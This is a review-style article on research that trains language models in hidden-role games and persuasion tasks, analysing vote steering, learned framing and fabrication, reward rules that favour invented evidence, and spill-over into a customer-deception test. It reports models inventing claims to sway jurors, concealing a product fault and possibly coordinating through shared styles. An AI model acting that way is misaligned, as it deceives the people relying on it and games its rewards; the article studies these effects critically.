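Lingzhe Zhang and colleagues base the reward for a message on the votes that follow it instead of on the next reply. They train the Minion in One Night Werewolf, who knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the Werewolf escapes the vote. During the discussion, the Minion chooses another player as a target and earns a reward when the others vote for that target and not for the Werewolf.

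The researchers repeated the experiment with five models and also trained them to influence team approval in Avalon, described below. The table gives the change, in percentage points, between the first and last 20 training steps:

| Model | Votes for the Minion's target | Votes that spare the Werewolf | Werewolf side's wins | Avalon: team vote goes the intended way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | +28.7 | +36.5 | +48.0 | +16.3 |
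| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.8 | +12.2 | +16.5 | +21.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | +5.8 | +3.4 | +5.8 | +18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 | +12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.1 | +3.3 | +4.1 | +10.6 |

A Minion can raise the first figure by choosing a player the others already suspect, without influencing anyone. The second figure is better evidence of influence because the other players are frozen models. If they vote for the Werewolf less often as training goes on, the Minion's behaviour must have changed their votes.

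The ranking of the models is uncertain because results vary widely between training runs. In four runs with Qwen2.5-7B, votes for the target rose by 16.5, 7.0, 26.3 and 10.9 points. The best of these runs nearly matches DeepSeek-7B. The table's figure for Qwen2.5-7B comes from only two runs, while the average of all four is about 15 points. The experiment shows that models can learn to redirect votes, but it doesn't show that one model family is reliably better at it.

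### Votes before and after a message

Avalon allows a cleaner measurement of a message's influence. The learning player sees a proposed mission team and writes one message about it. The other players vote on the team before and after reading the message. If the aim is to get the team approved, and approvals among the four other players rise from one to three, the share voting the intended way rises from 25% to 75%. The reward depends on whether the final vote goes the intended way, and an additional reward depends on the change in this share.

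All five models improved by at least 10 points, and the messages changed more individual votes in the intended direction. This task is easier to learn than vote steering because the aim is fixed, a single message comes just before the vote, and the first vote shows what would have happened without it. A language model may change its vote when asked again even if the message has no effect, but that alone wouldn't explain why the changes grew during training.

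Lingzhe Zhang and colleagues don't report approvals and rejections separately. If most of the intended outcomes were approvals, a general habit of urging approval could explain some of the improvement. Separate results would show whether the model had learned to argue for either outcome.

Longer messages may be one way to gain influence. Zheng Zhang and colleagues found that training made messages longer, and Qwen2.5-7B's messages grew in all four vote-steering runs. But DeepSeek-7B learned to steer votes with only a moderate increase in length, and its Avalon messages became shorter as they became more effective. Extra length is therefore not necessary for influence. Researchers could measure how much it helps by cutting the trained messages back to their original length and rerunning the votes.

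### Training a whole side to identify and influence

Lingzhe Zhang and colleagues then combined role identification and influence in complete games. One model controls every player on a side, such as all the villagers, while frozen models play the opponents. In simplified notation, the reward is

*R* = *a* × identification + *b* × influence + *c* × useful events − *d* × format errors − *e* × leaks

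The identification term is the average score for the players' private lists of suspects. For villagers, the influence term measures how often the others follow a player's call to vote out a Werewolf. Useful events include eliminating an opponent and protecting a teammate. Leaks are disclosures that the rules forbid. The letters *a* to *e* are fixed weights.

| Game | Win rate | Identification | Influence |
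|---|---|---|---|
| Six-player Werewolf | about 25% → nearly 100% | 0.05 → 0.70 | 0.10 → above 0.60 |
| Nine-player Werewolf | about 10% → 95–100% | Rises, then fluctuates | Reaches about 0.70 |
| Avalon | near 0% → 65–75% | Reaches 0.85–0.90 | Approaches 1 |

The researchers regard the win rate as a separate test because the reward doesn't include winning. But the reward does include voting out opponents, and the village wins by voting out all the Werewolves, so the test isn't fully separate from the reward.

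They also didn't train a whole side on identification alone or influence alone, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The closest comparison is their test of prompts without training. Instructions to both track roles and plan influence gave all five models their best win rates. Instructions to only plan influence raised the win rates of four models by 2 to 9 points but cut Qwen3-4B's from 21% to 12%.

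Lingzhe Zhang and colleagues suggest that planning how to influence other players can amplify mistaken suspicions. But villagers can benefit from agreeing on a target even when they are only guessing. When two of five surviving players are Werewolves, a villager who guesses at random picks a Werewolf half the time, and the three villagers can outvote the Werewolves if they vote together. Qwen3-4B's suspicions may therefore have been less accurate than random guesses, or its villagers may have pushed one another toward different targets. The drop could also be partly chance. The researchers don't give the number of games, but with 100 per condition, the drop would be about 1.7 standard errors.

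### Could the villagers have learned a private convention?

A win rate near 100% in six-player Werewolf is surprisingly high. With two Werewolves and a Seer, the Seer finds a Werewolf on the first night only 40% of the time, so in most games the villagers need other evidence before the first vote. They may notice contradictions in what the Werewolves say, but they may also learn to recognize each other.

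Every villager is the same trained model, and every Werewolf is a frozen model that never learns to imitate it. If the villagers develop a common phrase or style during training, anyone who speaks differently is probably a Werewolf. This could start by accident, because training would reward any habit that helped the village. A KL penalty might not prevent it, as with the silent crewmates in Among Us.

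The identification scores offer some evidence against a perfect code. Villagers who could recognize all their teammates would know both Werewolves and score 1.00, but the observed average is 0.70. That is close to the 0.67 a Villager scores by naming one real Werewolf and nobody else, which is enough to win a vote if the others follow. However, players who give their suspicions before hearing everyone speak would lower the average, so a weaker code remains possible.

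Models can also share habits that nobody trained them to have. When Hayler and colleagues had language models write programs to play coordination games, the programs often chose between equivalent options by alphabetical order. Two copies of a model may therefore be able to coordinate from the first game by using the same default.

A direct test would put an untrained model in one villager's seat. If the trained villagers voted it out much more often than they voted out one another, they would probably be relying on a shared style. Later tests against other Werewolf models kept the trained model in every village seat, so a shared style could have worked there too. Another check would be to train the Werewolves to imitate the villagers. In the self-play experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the Werewolves used the same model as the villagers, which made it harder to tell a player's side from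 style alone.

### Players trained only to win also share more

He et al. did not reward their Qwen3-4B players for influence or disclosure, but the reward for winning was enough to make them share some kinds of information more often. The last column shows the range across the ten runs with the lighter training recipe.

| Behaviour | After imitation | After 180 updates | Ten lighter runs |
|---|---|---|---|
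| Majority speeches that call for a vote against a named player | 8% | 32% | |
| Speeches that cite specific evidence, trained games | 11% | 17% | |
| Speeches that cite specific evidence, Spyfall | 1% | 21% | |
| Seers' speeches that announce an inspection | 35% | 63% | 60–100% |
| Werewolf votes in which all villagers agree | 35% | 64% | 57–76% |
| Speeches that nearly copy an earlier one | 19% | 43% | 45–59% |

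The increases in unanimous votes and in Seers' disclosures are the strongest results because they appeared in every repeated run. The evidence for better arguments is weaker. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labeled the speeches, and in a small sample, the researchers agreed with only about three-quarters of its labels for evidence and for reasoning about other players' minds. A rise from 11% to 17% could partly reflect labeling errors, although the increase in Spyfall is much larger. Across all the games, the model cited evidence in 22% of its majority speeches before training and 19% after 180 updates.

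Training for wins therefore more clearly taught players to announce what they knew and vote together than to justify an accusation. This makes sense in Werewolf because once the Seer has found a Werewolf, the village needs three people to vote the same way, and a long argument may add little.

The villagers also copied one another. In the game where they repeated their Seer's speech and voted out a Werewolf, Shirley repeated even the part about herself, referring to herself by name. This habit could hurt them if a Werewolf claimed to be the Seer before the real one spoke. A test with false Seer claims could show whether the villagers judge a claim or follow the first confident one.

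After 240 updates, explicit calls for votes had fallen back to 14% of majority speeches, although votes on the trained games had become even more accurate. By then, many speeches used a formula such as "I'm leaning toward" followed by a name. The players may have learned to coordinate without explicitly asking for votes.

Sharing more can also be a mistake. In Chameleon, the citizens must show that they know the secret word without giving it away. After 180 updates, they used the word as their clue 20% of the time, compared with 5% after imitation. In Spyfall, however, players named the secret location less often (8% compared with 14%). The players had not trained on either game, so they had never received a reward for deciding when to keep such a secret.

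### Effective arguments and true ones

An argument can lead listeners to the right vote while giving them less information. In another example from *The Stackelberg Speaker*, the Seer's draft reveals that they checked Player 5 and found a Werewolf. The rewrite leaves out the check and argues that Player 5 agreed too quickly with another suspicious player the day before. The next speaker finds this convincing and promises to vote for Player 5.

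The rewrite may be the better move because hiding the check protects the Seer from the Werewolves, but it also replaces nearly conclusive evidence with a weak clue. The reward for the next reply is the same whether the listener has learned something or merely agreed.

Researchers often can't rely on listeners to distinguish being informed from merely being swayed. When the models tested by Yang and colleagues already trusted an accuser, a direct or hinted accusation raised their suspicion of the target by 0.94 if the accuser was a villager and by 0.96 if the accuser was a Werewolf. Villagers' direct accusations had twice the effect of their hints. Some of that difference may be justified, since a Seer who has checked someone can speak more firmly. Still, a speaker rewarded for such reactions could learn to sound certain without better evidence.

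*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) measures the effects of rewarding belief change alone in training. The experiment uses records of historical trials at the Old Bailey, a London criminal court. The trained model plays the prosecutor and has a fixed list of evidence. Another model plays a juror and gives its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The reward is the juror's final probability minus the initial one, plus a small reward for correct formatting.

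With a juror who started at 0.10, training raised Qwen3-4B's average effect from 0.49 to 0.86. Invented claims per trial rose from about one to more than six. Speeches that used logical arguments also tended to persuade the juror more, so honest persuasion was possible, but the reward did not favor it over invention.

Wei and colleagues then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of manipulative or misleading tactic that a language-model judge found. A tactic now increased the reward only if it raised the probability of conviction by more than 30 percentage points. After 200 updates, Qwen3-4B used 57% fewer such tactics, but its effect on the juror grew by only 27%. Starting with honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini worked better, with 72% fewer tactics and a 31% larger effect. Training the model to recognize invented claims made it almost perfect at recognizing them but hardly changed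 how often it used misleading tactics.

Chen and colleagues avoid the gullible listener altogether. In their cooperative task, a program calculates how certain each listener should be from the facts that listener has received. The basic reward for new facts is

*R* = 0.7 × Σ log₂(*P* after / *P* before)

where *P* is a listener's calculated probability of the correct answer and the sum excludes the speaker. If a true statement raises this probability from 0.25 to 0.50 for two listeners, the speaker earns 0.7 × (1 + 1) = 1.4. Repeating a fact that the listeners already have earns nothing, and confident wording makes no difference. If a speaker corrects its own false statement, the program calculates the reward as if the false statement had never been made, so the speaker can't profit from creating an error and then fixing it.

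These rewards differ in what they check:

| Reward | Does it favour the right suspect or answer? | Does it check the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Winning, for a villager | Indirectly | No |
| Belief change in Among Us, for a crewmate | Yes | No |
| Next reply in *The Stackelberg Speaker* | Only if the speaker's own judgement is right | No |
| Vote steering, for the Minion | No, it favours a wrong suspect | No |
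| Combined training, for villagers | Yes | No |
| Belief change with Wei and colleagues' penalty | No | Yes, with a language-model judge |
| Chen and colleagues' reward | Yes | Yes, with a program |

Researchers could use part of Chen and colleagues' method in hidden-role games. The game program records whom the Seer checked, who was in a room with a body and how everyone voted, so it could withhold the reward when a speaker misstates any of these. Other useful statements are harder to check. Suppose Kate says that Tom's defence sounds rehearsed. She may be sincere and right about Tom, but nothing in the game record would prove it, so a reward that counted only checkable facts would give her no credit for noticing.

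## What trained players lie about

A reward that doesn't depend on evidence allows lying, and players on the hidden side usually have to mislead others to win. Studies of trained players use several overlapping terms for this deception. In the examples below, Tom and Max are again the Werewolves, Ruth is the Seer and Paul is an ordinary Villager.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Stating something the speaker knows to be false | Tom says that he is a Villager |
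| Fabrication | Stating invented evidence | Tom says that he checked Ruth last night |
| Framing | Accusing a player whom the speaker knows to be innocent | Tom says that Paul's silence is suspicious |
| Concealment | Leaving out a relevant fact | Ruth doesn't mention that she checked Tom |
| Equivocation | Misleading others with vague words | Asked about Max, Tom says that it is too early to judge anyone |

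Players can lie by fabricating facts, but they can also frame someone without stating a false one. A player who knows Paul is innocent can cite his silence as grounds for suspicion, and Paul may really have been silent. If Kate makes the same accusation because she honestly suspects him, she is only mistaken. So readers can't tell from a transcript whether a player lied unless they also know what that player knew.

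Deception can come from the role, from the reward or from neither. A model playing Tom has to hide its role, so it will mislead others even without training on the game. Sarkar and colleagues also rewarded their imposters directly for misleading crewmates, by reversing the belief-change reward. Their crewmates invented evidence too, although neither their role nor their reward called for it.

### Crewmates who invent evidence

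Sarkar and colleagues report that crewmates often made up evidence against the true imposter and said "whatever is most convincing" to get the votes. The belief-change reward allowed this because it was as high for an invented sighting of the imposter as for a real one.

That makes honesty a disadvantage whenever a crewmate has little to report. Suppose Blue has correctly guessed that Green is the imposter. Naming Green earns +0.20, and adding a sighting of Green near the body earns +0.55. If Blue has seen something useful in three meetings out of ten, telling the truth earns an average of

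0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.31

while inventing a sighting whenever one is missing earns 0.55.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies the same problem in programming. A model has to say whether a piece of code is correct. If it answers that the code has a bug, it must give an example that makes the code fail, and a program checks the example. If it answers that the code is correct, it gets paid even when there is a bug that the tests miss. In the simplest version of the analysis, honesty survives training when

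*p* × *r*/*b* > 1

where *p* is the chance of finding a valid example, *r* is the payment for one, and *b* is the payment for bluffing. A model that succeeds 30% of the time needs *r* to be more than 3.3 times *b*. Practice raises *p*, so the outcome depends on whether the model gets good at finding bugs before it learns to bluff. In Among Us, the equivalent of *p* is how often a crewmate has seen something incriminating. Crewmates can raise it by moving around more cleverly, but it also depends on luck.

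The crewmates may not have known their statements were false. The crewmate who reported the death of a player still present and talking was probably confused, since a deliberate liar would have picked a more plausible story. Sarkar and colleagues say it is unclear whether such statements come from the poor recall of small models or would persist in larger ones. They don't report how often crewmates invented evidence.

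The original RWKV model already made up stories about the game, so training may have favored the stories that helped convict the imposter rather than taught the model to make them up. Larger models without game training make things up much less. *Telling FIBS* (2026) collects statements from Among Us games between seven models with at least 27 billion parameters. Crewmates lied so rarely that the researchers produced all 1,616 examples of lying crewmates by instructing the models to state a particular falsehood. Training one of these larger models with the belief-change reward would show whether the reward alone is enough to make crewmates lie.

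### Werewolves learn not to confess

An untrained model can be bad at the deception a Werewolf needs. In the first round of Latent Space Policy Optimization, Xu and colleagues found three groups of Werewolf statements. In the largest, the Werewolf hid its role or posed as a Villager. In a smaller group, it claimed to be the Seer or the Doctor, and in the third, it accidentally revealed that it was a Werewolf.

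In later rounds, the confessions disappeared and two new groups of statements emerged. In one, the Werewolf claimed to be the Seer and reported invented inspections. In the other, it defended its partner and cast suspicion on someone else. These lies emerged without a rule favouring them, because fine-tuning favoured whatever kinds of statement won more games, and a Werewolf who confesses usually loses.

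Xu and colleagues base this description on the statements from 100 games per round. They don't report what share of the statements fell into each group, so fake Seer reports may have been common or rare. The method also adds a group in every round, which guarantees some increase in apparent variety but does less to explain why the confessions disappeared.

The Seer also learned to conceal its role. In one group of statements from later rounds, it did so while steering the discussion away from players it had checked and found innocent. This deception helps the village, since a Seer who speaks openly may die the next night.

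### Fewer false facts and more framing

He and colleagues counted different kinds of deception before and after training. These are the shares of the hidden side's speeches in their games against Gemma-3-27B:

| The speaker | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a known falsehood | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Frames a known innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
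| Tells a white lie | 7% | 10% | 6% | 3% |

A white lie here means insincere agreement, praise, thanks or reassurance, such as when Max says he trusts Kate and then votes against her.

By 180 updates, imitation accounts for more than half of the fall in known falsehoods, but reinforcement learning accounts for most of the rise in framing. The three rows add up to 44% before training and 48% after 180 updates. The sum isn't exact, because one speech can have several labels and the first row leaves out one of the games. Still, it fits He and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning changed how the hidden side deceived more than how much it deceived.

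The trained players may have come to prefer accusations because the game record can't refute them. Anyone can check Tom's claim that Paul voted for Ruth yesterday, but nobody can disprove his claim that Paul seems nervous. A player rewarded only for winning could learn this difference without any penalty for lying, because a villager who catches a false statement will probably vote against the speaker.

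Hidden players sometimes framed innocent players by repeating an opponent's accusation. In a game of Chameleon, a Citizen argued that Laura's clue, "south", didn't fit the topic. The Chameleon repeated the argument almost word for word, although, as the only hidden player, it knew that Laura was innocent. All five players, including Laura, voted for her, and the Chameleon won. After 120 updates, 45% of the hidden side's speeches nearly copied something an opponent had said, compared with 2% after imitation training. The share fell to 3% after 240 updates, while framing continued to rise, so copying can't explain the whole increase in framing.

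The fall in known falsehoods may not contradict the fake Seer reports that Xu and colleagues describe. He and colleagues labelled false claims about the speaker's own role separately and don't report how often players made them at each stage, so their trained Werewolves may still have posed as the Seer. The opponents also differed. Xu and colleagues' Werewolves practised against copies of the same model, which may have been easier to fool with an invented inspection.

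### How far to trust the labels

Claude Sonnet 5.5 labeled the speeches. It was given each game with everyone's role and private information, but not the result or which version of the model was playing. It could give a speech any of twelve labels and had to support each one with a quotation from the speech. A program then deleted 68 of the 19,798 labels because their quotations did not appear in the speech.

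Knowing the roles lets the labeler separate lies from mistakes. If Kate wrongly accuses Paul, her accusation doesn't count as framing, because she doesn't know his role. Quotations make it harder for the labeler to invent a statement, but it can still misinterpret a real one.

He and colleagues checked 40 labels themselves and agreed with all 16 that were for framing or white lies. With only 16 labels, the true error rate for these categories could still be as high as 17% at the 95% confidence level. They don't report a check of the known-falsehood labels, and they didn't look for lies that Claude had missed. If trained players lied more subtly, Claude might have missed more of their lies, which would exaggerate the fall from 20% to 8%.

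The falsehood figures also leave out Undercover, where lying is a normal way to stay hidden. An Undercover who works out the Civilians' word will describe that word as if it were their own. After 180 updates, the hidden side did this in 50% of its speeches. The labels also cover only the main training run, not the ten lighter ones.

Without such labels, researchers often use the speaker's role to decide what counts as a lie. Kao and colleagues, for example, count everything a mafia member says as a lie, even a true remark about who voted for whom. Their comparison of GPT-4o with humans therefore measures how well the mafia blends in, not how often or how well it lies.

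*Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how comparing the language of Werewolves and villagers can mislead. The study covered 5,404 public statements from Chinese Werewolf games between 12 models. Ordinary Werewolves used more words expressing certainty than ordinary villagers did, and also more words expressing uncertainty. They scored higher on emotional language too, but nearly all of that difference came from one word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence". Removing it from the word list cut the difference from 0.139 to 0.002 matches per 100 tokens. Werewolves also have different knowledge and goals from villagers, so differences in how they speak aren't necessarily signs of lying.

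### Lying to a customer

To find out whether these habits carry over to ordinary conversations, He and colleagues used AI-LieDar, a test that Su and colleagues published in 2025. The model plays an assistant with a reason to hide bad news. In one example, it has to answer questions about a product with a faulty zipper. Judges then classify each dialogue as truthful, as a partial lie (concealing or equivocating) or as outright falsification. These are the results over 290 dialogues:

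| | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 15.5% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 23.9% |
| Partial lie | 22.4% | 27.2% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| Falsification | 62.1% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 30.8% |

Between imitation and 240 updates, falsification fell from 47% to 31% and partial lies rose from 27% to 45%. The fall in falsification was statistically significant (95% interval of 9 to 23 points), but the change in the share of truthful dialogues was not.

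That result doesn't prove that honesty stayed the same. If we treat the two sets of dialogues as independent, the change in truthful answers could be anywhere from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 5. The test is large enough to rule out a collapse in honesty but not a moderate decline.

Qwen became more truthful after the imitation stage, even though its training examples included winning turns by Werewolves and other hidden players. It named the zipper problem more often than the untrained model, which tended to deny any known issues. This is evidence against the idea that practice at lying makes a model lie everywhere. The examples came from stronger models, so Qwen may have learned their general way of answering along with their tactics.

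After reinforcement learning, the model avoided flat falsehoods both in the games and in AI-LieDar. He and colleagues see this as the same preference carrying over. That is plausible, but in the games players mostly used framing instead, while in AI-LieDar they concealed and equivocated. The trained model also took no action on about 4% of its turns in AI-LieDar, compared with 0.1% after imitation, so some of the change may come from damaged conversation skills. GPT-6-Luna played both the human and the judges, so a systematic error in its judgements would affect every result.

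A better experiment would train one copy of the model only on majority roles and another only on hidden roles. If partial lies rose equally in both copies, practice at deceiving would not be the cause.

### Deception without game training

Reinforcement learning does not have to teach models to frame other players from scratch, and may only have strengthened the behaviour. In Mini-Mafia, Costa and Vicente found that mafia members almost always responded to the detective's accusation by accusing the detective, although none of the models had trained on this game. In one game, the detective, Diana, correctly reports that Bob is the mafia member. Bob calls her claim "suspiciously convenient" and says he will vote against her. The villager, played by Claude Sonnet 4, says it is leaning towards believing Diana but then votes against her.

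In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us with Llama 3.2. Of the statements they counted as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, 2.2% were false statements and 0.7% were concealment. The rest were unclear or incomplete. Deceptive statements were more common in games with more ejections, but none of the three types predicted who won.

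They suggest that safety training discourages open lies and leaves vague answers as the safer option. However, a small model may also be vague because it has lost track of the game. Gemini assigned the labels and agreed with human coders on 86% of 50 sampled statements. The categories also don't include framing. If an imposter says that Ruth's behaviour seems odd, Gemini might label this equivocation, so the figures aren't comparable with those of He and colleagues.

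Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, asked players whether each of their own statements was deceptive. They report that Werewolves deceived in 31% of turns, but their table by role lists 56 of 74 Werewolf statements (76%) and 107 of 150 villager statements (71%) as deceptive. They don't explain the discrepancy. The villagers' figure also shows a problem with asking the speaker, because many villagers counted caution or leaving something out as deception.

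Of the 284 statements in *WOLF* that speakers labeled as deceptive and sorted by type, 45% left out relevant information and only 10% were fabrications. Listeners flagged 58% of omissions and 40% of fabrications, which contradicts Agarwal and colleagues' claim that listeners caught fabrications more reliably. If listeners do overlook invented facts, a reward for winning would do little to discourage fabrication.

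All these studies analyze speech, but players can also mislead others through their actions, such as when an imposter pretends to work on a task. *Lies We Can See* (2026) therefore moves Among Us into Minecraft, where models that process images see each other move and act. An analysis of speech alone would miss a player who learned to say little and fake tasks convincingly.

### Deceiving and detecting

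Training might make players better at deceiving than at detecting deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested language models in a text version of the game *Among Us*. The prompts gave only the rules and each player's objective, without telling anyone to lie. They rated each model's skill at deceiving on an Elo scale, like the one used for chess players. According to a summary of the results, the most advanced models seemed to win more because they were better at deceiving, not at detecting deception.

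That isn't direct evidence about reinforcement learning, because none of the models had trained on the game that way. They also differed in size and training data. Milkowski and Weninger write that reinforcement-trained models are often better at producing deception than detecting it, but the two papers they cite for this claim address a different question, whether deceptive behaviour survives safety training.

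The experiment by He and colleagues is more direct, and training improved both sides. Across all six games against Gemma, 180 updates raised the majority side's win rate from 44% to 61% and the hidden side's from 52% to 74%. The hidden side gained only slightly more, and its improvement disappeared against an unfamiliar opponent.

Win rates don't measure deception, because an imposter can win by killing efficiently without deceiving anyone. Mirakhor (2026) used a test called AmongUs-X to compare 21 model families in more than 8,700 games. Players report their beliefs at fixed points during each meeting, and the test measures deception, detection and influence separately. Running it on a model before and after reinforcement learning would show which of these skills had changed.

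### Permitted play or learned dishonesty

One reason not to worry about these results is that lying is part of the game. Every player knows that the Werewolves will lie, and the Mini-Mafia prompt lists deception among the ways to win. A model that refused to lie as Tom would be failing at its task, and one that lies well may only be following instructions.

This is a good defence of the hidden side, but a weaker one of crewmates, who misled the teammates they were supposed to inform. Sarkar and colleagues note that human players do the same in Among Us, but they still consider the behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game. Someone who invents evidence for a correct conclusion is hard to rely on, because nobody can tell which of their conclusions have real support.

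The more serious worry is that a model may carry dishonesty it learned in a game into other settings. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found dishonest behaviour when as little as 1% of the examples in a fine-tuning set showed harmful or otherwise unwanted behaviour. That experiment didn't involve games with agreed rules, and a clearly labeled role might keep a model from lying outside the game. The AI-LieDar results are the closest test of this, and they point to a change in the form of dishonesty rather than a clear increase. Evasive answers could still be worse for a customer than false ones if they are harder to notice. He and colleagues recommend that developers monitor deception both in and out of the games if they use such training outside research.

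Xu and colleagues warn that someone could adapt their methods for manipulation or misinformation. They add that their agent could also help identify deceptive content.

### Rewarding truthfulness

Sarkar and colleagues name truthfulness as an important goal for future work, but later training studies of hidden-role games have mostly not pursued it. Neither He and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues rewarded truthfulness. Ye and colleagues came closest by labeling a speech unacceptable if it contradicted the known facts. That rule catches careless errors but can miss a Werewolf's invented inspection if it agrees with everything the other players know.

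A general reward for truth would also ruin the game. If every player answered truthfully, the villagers could ask each one whether they were a Werewolf and vote accordingly. Researchers could reward truthfulness only on the majority side, but even there some lies are useful, such as a Servant's bluffs to protect Merlin in Avalon. They would have to exempt these lies from the reward or accept that the good side will lose more games.

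In Among Us, where the game program can check claims about who was where, the simplest version would be a fine for false sightings. In the earlier example, inventing a sighting earned Blue 0.35 more than a bare accusation. A fine removes this incentive if

fine × chance of detection > 0.35

If the program catches half of all inventions, the fine has to exceed 0.70.

Such a rule would check whether a statement is true, not whether Blue believes it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that rewarding truth can still encourage honesty, because a speaker has the best chance of a reward when saying what they believe is most likely true. It compares this with a football referee who is rewarded for every call that a perfect video review confirms. But if the review makes predictable mistakes, a referee who learns them may earn more rewards by making calls he knows are wrong.

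A penalty for false sightings would have a similar gap. Crewmates could avoid it by inventing impressions instead, such as Green seeming nervous, because the program can't check them.

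## Tests with humans, unfamiliar models and unseen games

Most of the results so far come from games between language models, often the same models that played in training. Tests with people, unfamiliar models and new games show how much of the skill transfers.

### One AI among six people

Xu and colleagues recruited 160 people to play seven-player Werewolf with their agent. In this agent, a language model proposes three actions and a trained network chooses one. Participants had to be adults fluent in English but didn't need experience with the game.

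Of these people, 140 formed 20 groups of seven, and each group played 30 games. All seven people played in ten of the games. In another ten, the trained agent took one person's seat, and in the last ten, a language model without the trained network took it. Everybody knew which player was the AI. These are the seventh player's win rates:

| Player seated with six people | On the village side | As a Werewolf | Overall |
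|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 38% | 66% | 52% |
| Trained agent | 36% | 67% | 52% |
| Language model without the network | 29% | 54% | 42% |

The 52% win rate for people is weak evidence of how well they played. When all seven players are human, one side wins and the other loses, so a typical player who spends half the games on each side wins about 50% of them at any skill level. Comparing the rows is more useful. Replacing a person with the trained agent left the win rate unchanged, but replacing one with the plain language model lowered it by 10 points.

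Each overall figure comes from 200 games, so the difference between two figures has a standard error of about 5 points. That is precise enough to detect a clearly weak player, but the trained agent could still be up to 10 points better or worse than a person.

The other 20 participants each played ten games with six copies of the agent. They won 48% of their games, compared with 50% for a seventh copy in their place. Xu and colleagues say the agent did better than people, but the gap is far too small to support that.

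People knew which player was the AI, so they could distrust it from the start or study its habits over several games. This makes the agent's result a little more impressive, but it also means the study can't show whether people would have mistaken the agent for a human.

### Expert players and a blind test

Ye and colleagues tested their KTO-trained 72B model against stronger opponents, 14 people who had each played more than 1,000 games of Werewolf. In 20 nine-player games, the model controlled every player on one side and people controlled the other. It won five of ten games as the villagers and seven of ten as the Werewolves, or 60% overall.

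With 20 games, the 95% interval for the model's win rate runs from about 39% to 78%. A model exactly as good as the experts would win at least 12 of 20 games a quarter of the time. The result rules out a model that almost always loses to experts, but it doesn't show that the model is better than they are.

In one of these games, the human Werewolves attacked their own partner on the first night, and the Witch, played by the model, saved that player. The partner then claimed to be the Seer and gave the Witch and the Guard careful instructions. The real Seer had made only a short speech. The Witch, the Guard and one Villager sided with the three Werewolves and voted the real Seer out, 6–3. Another Villager had noticed that the false Seer slipped by explaining what a Werewolf in that position would do. The next day the villagers recognized their mistake, eliminated the false Seer and went on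 to win.

Ye and colleagues also ran 30 games that mixed two to seven people with several models. The 72B model won 61.8% of the time, with a standard error of 8.3 points, while the human average was 54%. Those figures are consistent with 21 wins in 34 appearances. The model's lead over the humans is less than one standard error, but it had to cooperate with people as well as compete against them.

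In both sets of games, each person had to decide whether every other player was human or AI. They had no advance information that AI was taking part. These are the shares of correct judgements about each model:

| Model | People judged correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.6% |
| Two-stage agent | 76.1% |
| Imitation-trained 72B model | 53.0% |
| KTO-trained 72B model | 48.9% |

Most of the human-like style came from imitating expert games, since the model was already hard to detect before KTO. Ye and colleagues describe the 48.9% detection rate as below chance and conclude that the model passed a specialized Turing test. That conclusion also depends on how often people mistook other humans for AI, which they don't report. If people labeled 49% of the model's players as AI but only 20% of the humans, they could still tell the two apart fairly well. Ye and colleagues also don't report the number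 of judgements, so the 4-point difference between the last two models may be random variation.

### Reading human players

A separate test removes the effect of the model's own speeches. Ye and colleagues set aside 51 recorded human games and had models cast the villagers' votes and predict roles from the same evidence. The test covered 484 votes.

| | Votes for a Werewolf | F1 for identifying Werewolves |
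|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-72B | 66.5% | 0.55 |
| After imitation | 71.1% | 0.73 |
| After KTO | 73.8% | 0.73 |
| Human players | 76.7% | 0.74 |

The trained model came close to the humans, but KTO contributed little to the improvement. Nearly all of the rise in F1 came from imitation, and KTO left the score unchanged. KTO raised voting accuracy by only 2.7 points, about one standard error assuming the two sets of votes are independent. The recordings came from the same collection of expert games as the training data, so the test doesn't show how well the model would read beginners or people who play in a different style.

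### Persuading volunteers

Zheng Zhang and colleagues tested their speech rewriter with 16 volunteers, ten of whom had played Werewolf before. Each volunteer played five games with six AI players drawn at random from a pool of agents, for a total of 80 games.

| Player | Win rate | Votes received per game |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 40.0% | 2.06 |
| ReAct | 20.7% | 3.21 |
| ReAct with the rewriter | 28.8% | 2.34 |
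| LSPO | 41.3% | 1.83 |
| LSPO with the rewriter | 44.1% | 1.58 |

Both agents won more often with the rewriter, but each win rate has a standard error of roughly 5 points, so either gain could be due to chance. The table also combines results from both sides. Werewolves win more often in this game, so an agent that happened to draw that role more often would look stronger.

Zheng Zhang and colleagues also report that the volunteers voted less often against agents that used the rewriter. This would be the most direct evidence that a speaker trained on a simulated listener can influence people. However, a single volunteer's reported average votes against the six agents add up to 5.46 per game. A seven-player game under these rules has at most five votes, even if the Guardian blocks every kill, so the averages must use a different definition or contain an error.

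### Ratings from people or from a model

Lingzhe Zhang and colleagues compared complete games of nine-player Werewolf rather than having people play with their model. Evaluators gave each game five scores from 1 to 5. They saw everyone's role, the speeches and votes, and the villagers' private notes, but were not told whether the villagers were trained.

| What evaluators scored | Untrained | Trained |
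|---|---|---|
| Overall value | 1.43 | 2.52 |
| Reading other players | 1.35 | 2.25 |
| Influence and coordination | 1.54 | 2.70 |
| Strategic correctness | 1.21 | 2.38 |
| Human-like play | 1.64 | 2.00 |

The first four improvements were statistically significant in a comparison of matched games, but the gain in human-likeness was not (*p* = 0.067). The trained villagers still repeated accusations and changed their suspicions abruptly. Their best score, 2.70, was below the middle of the scale.

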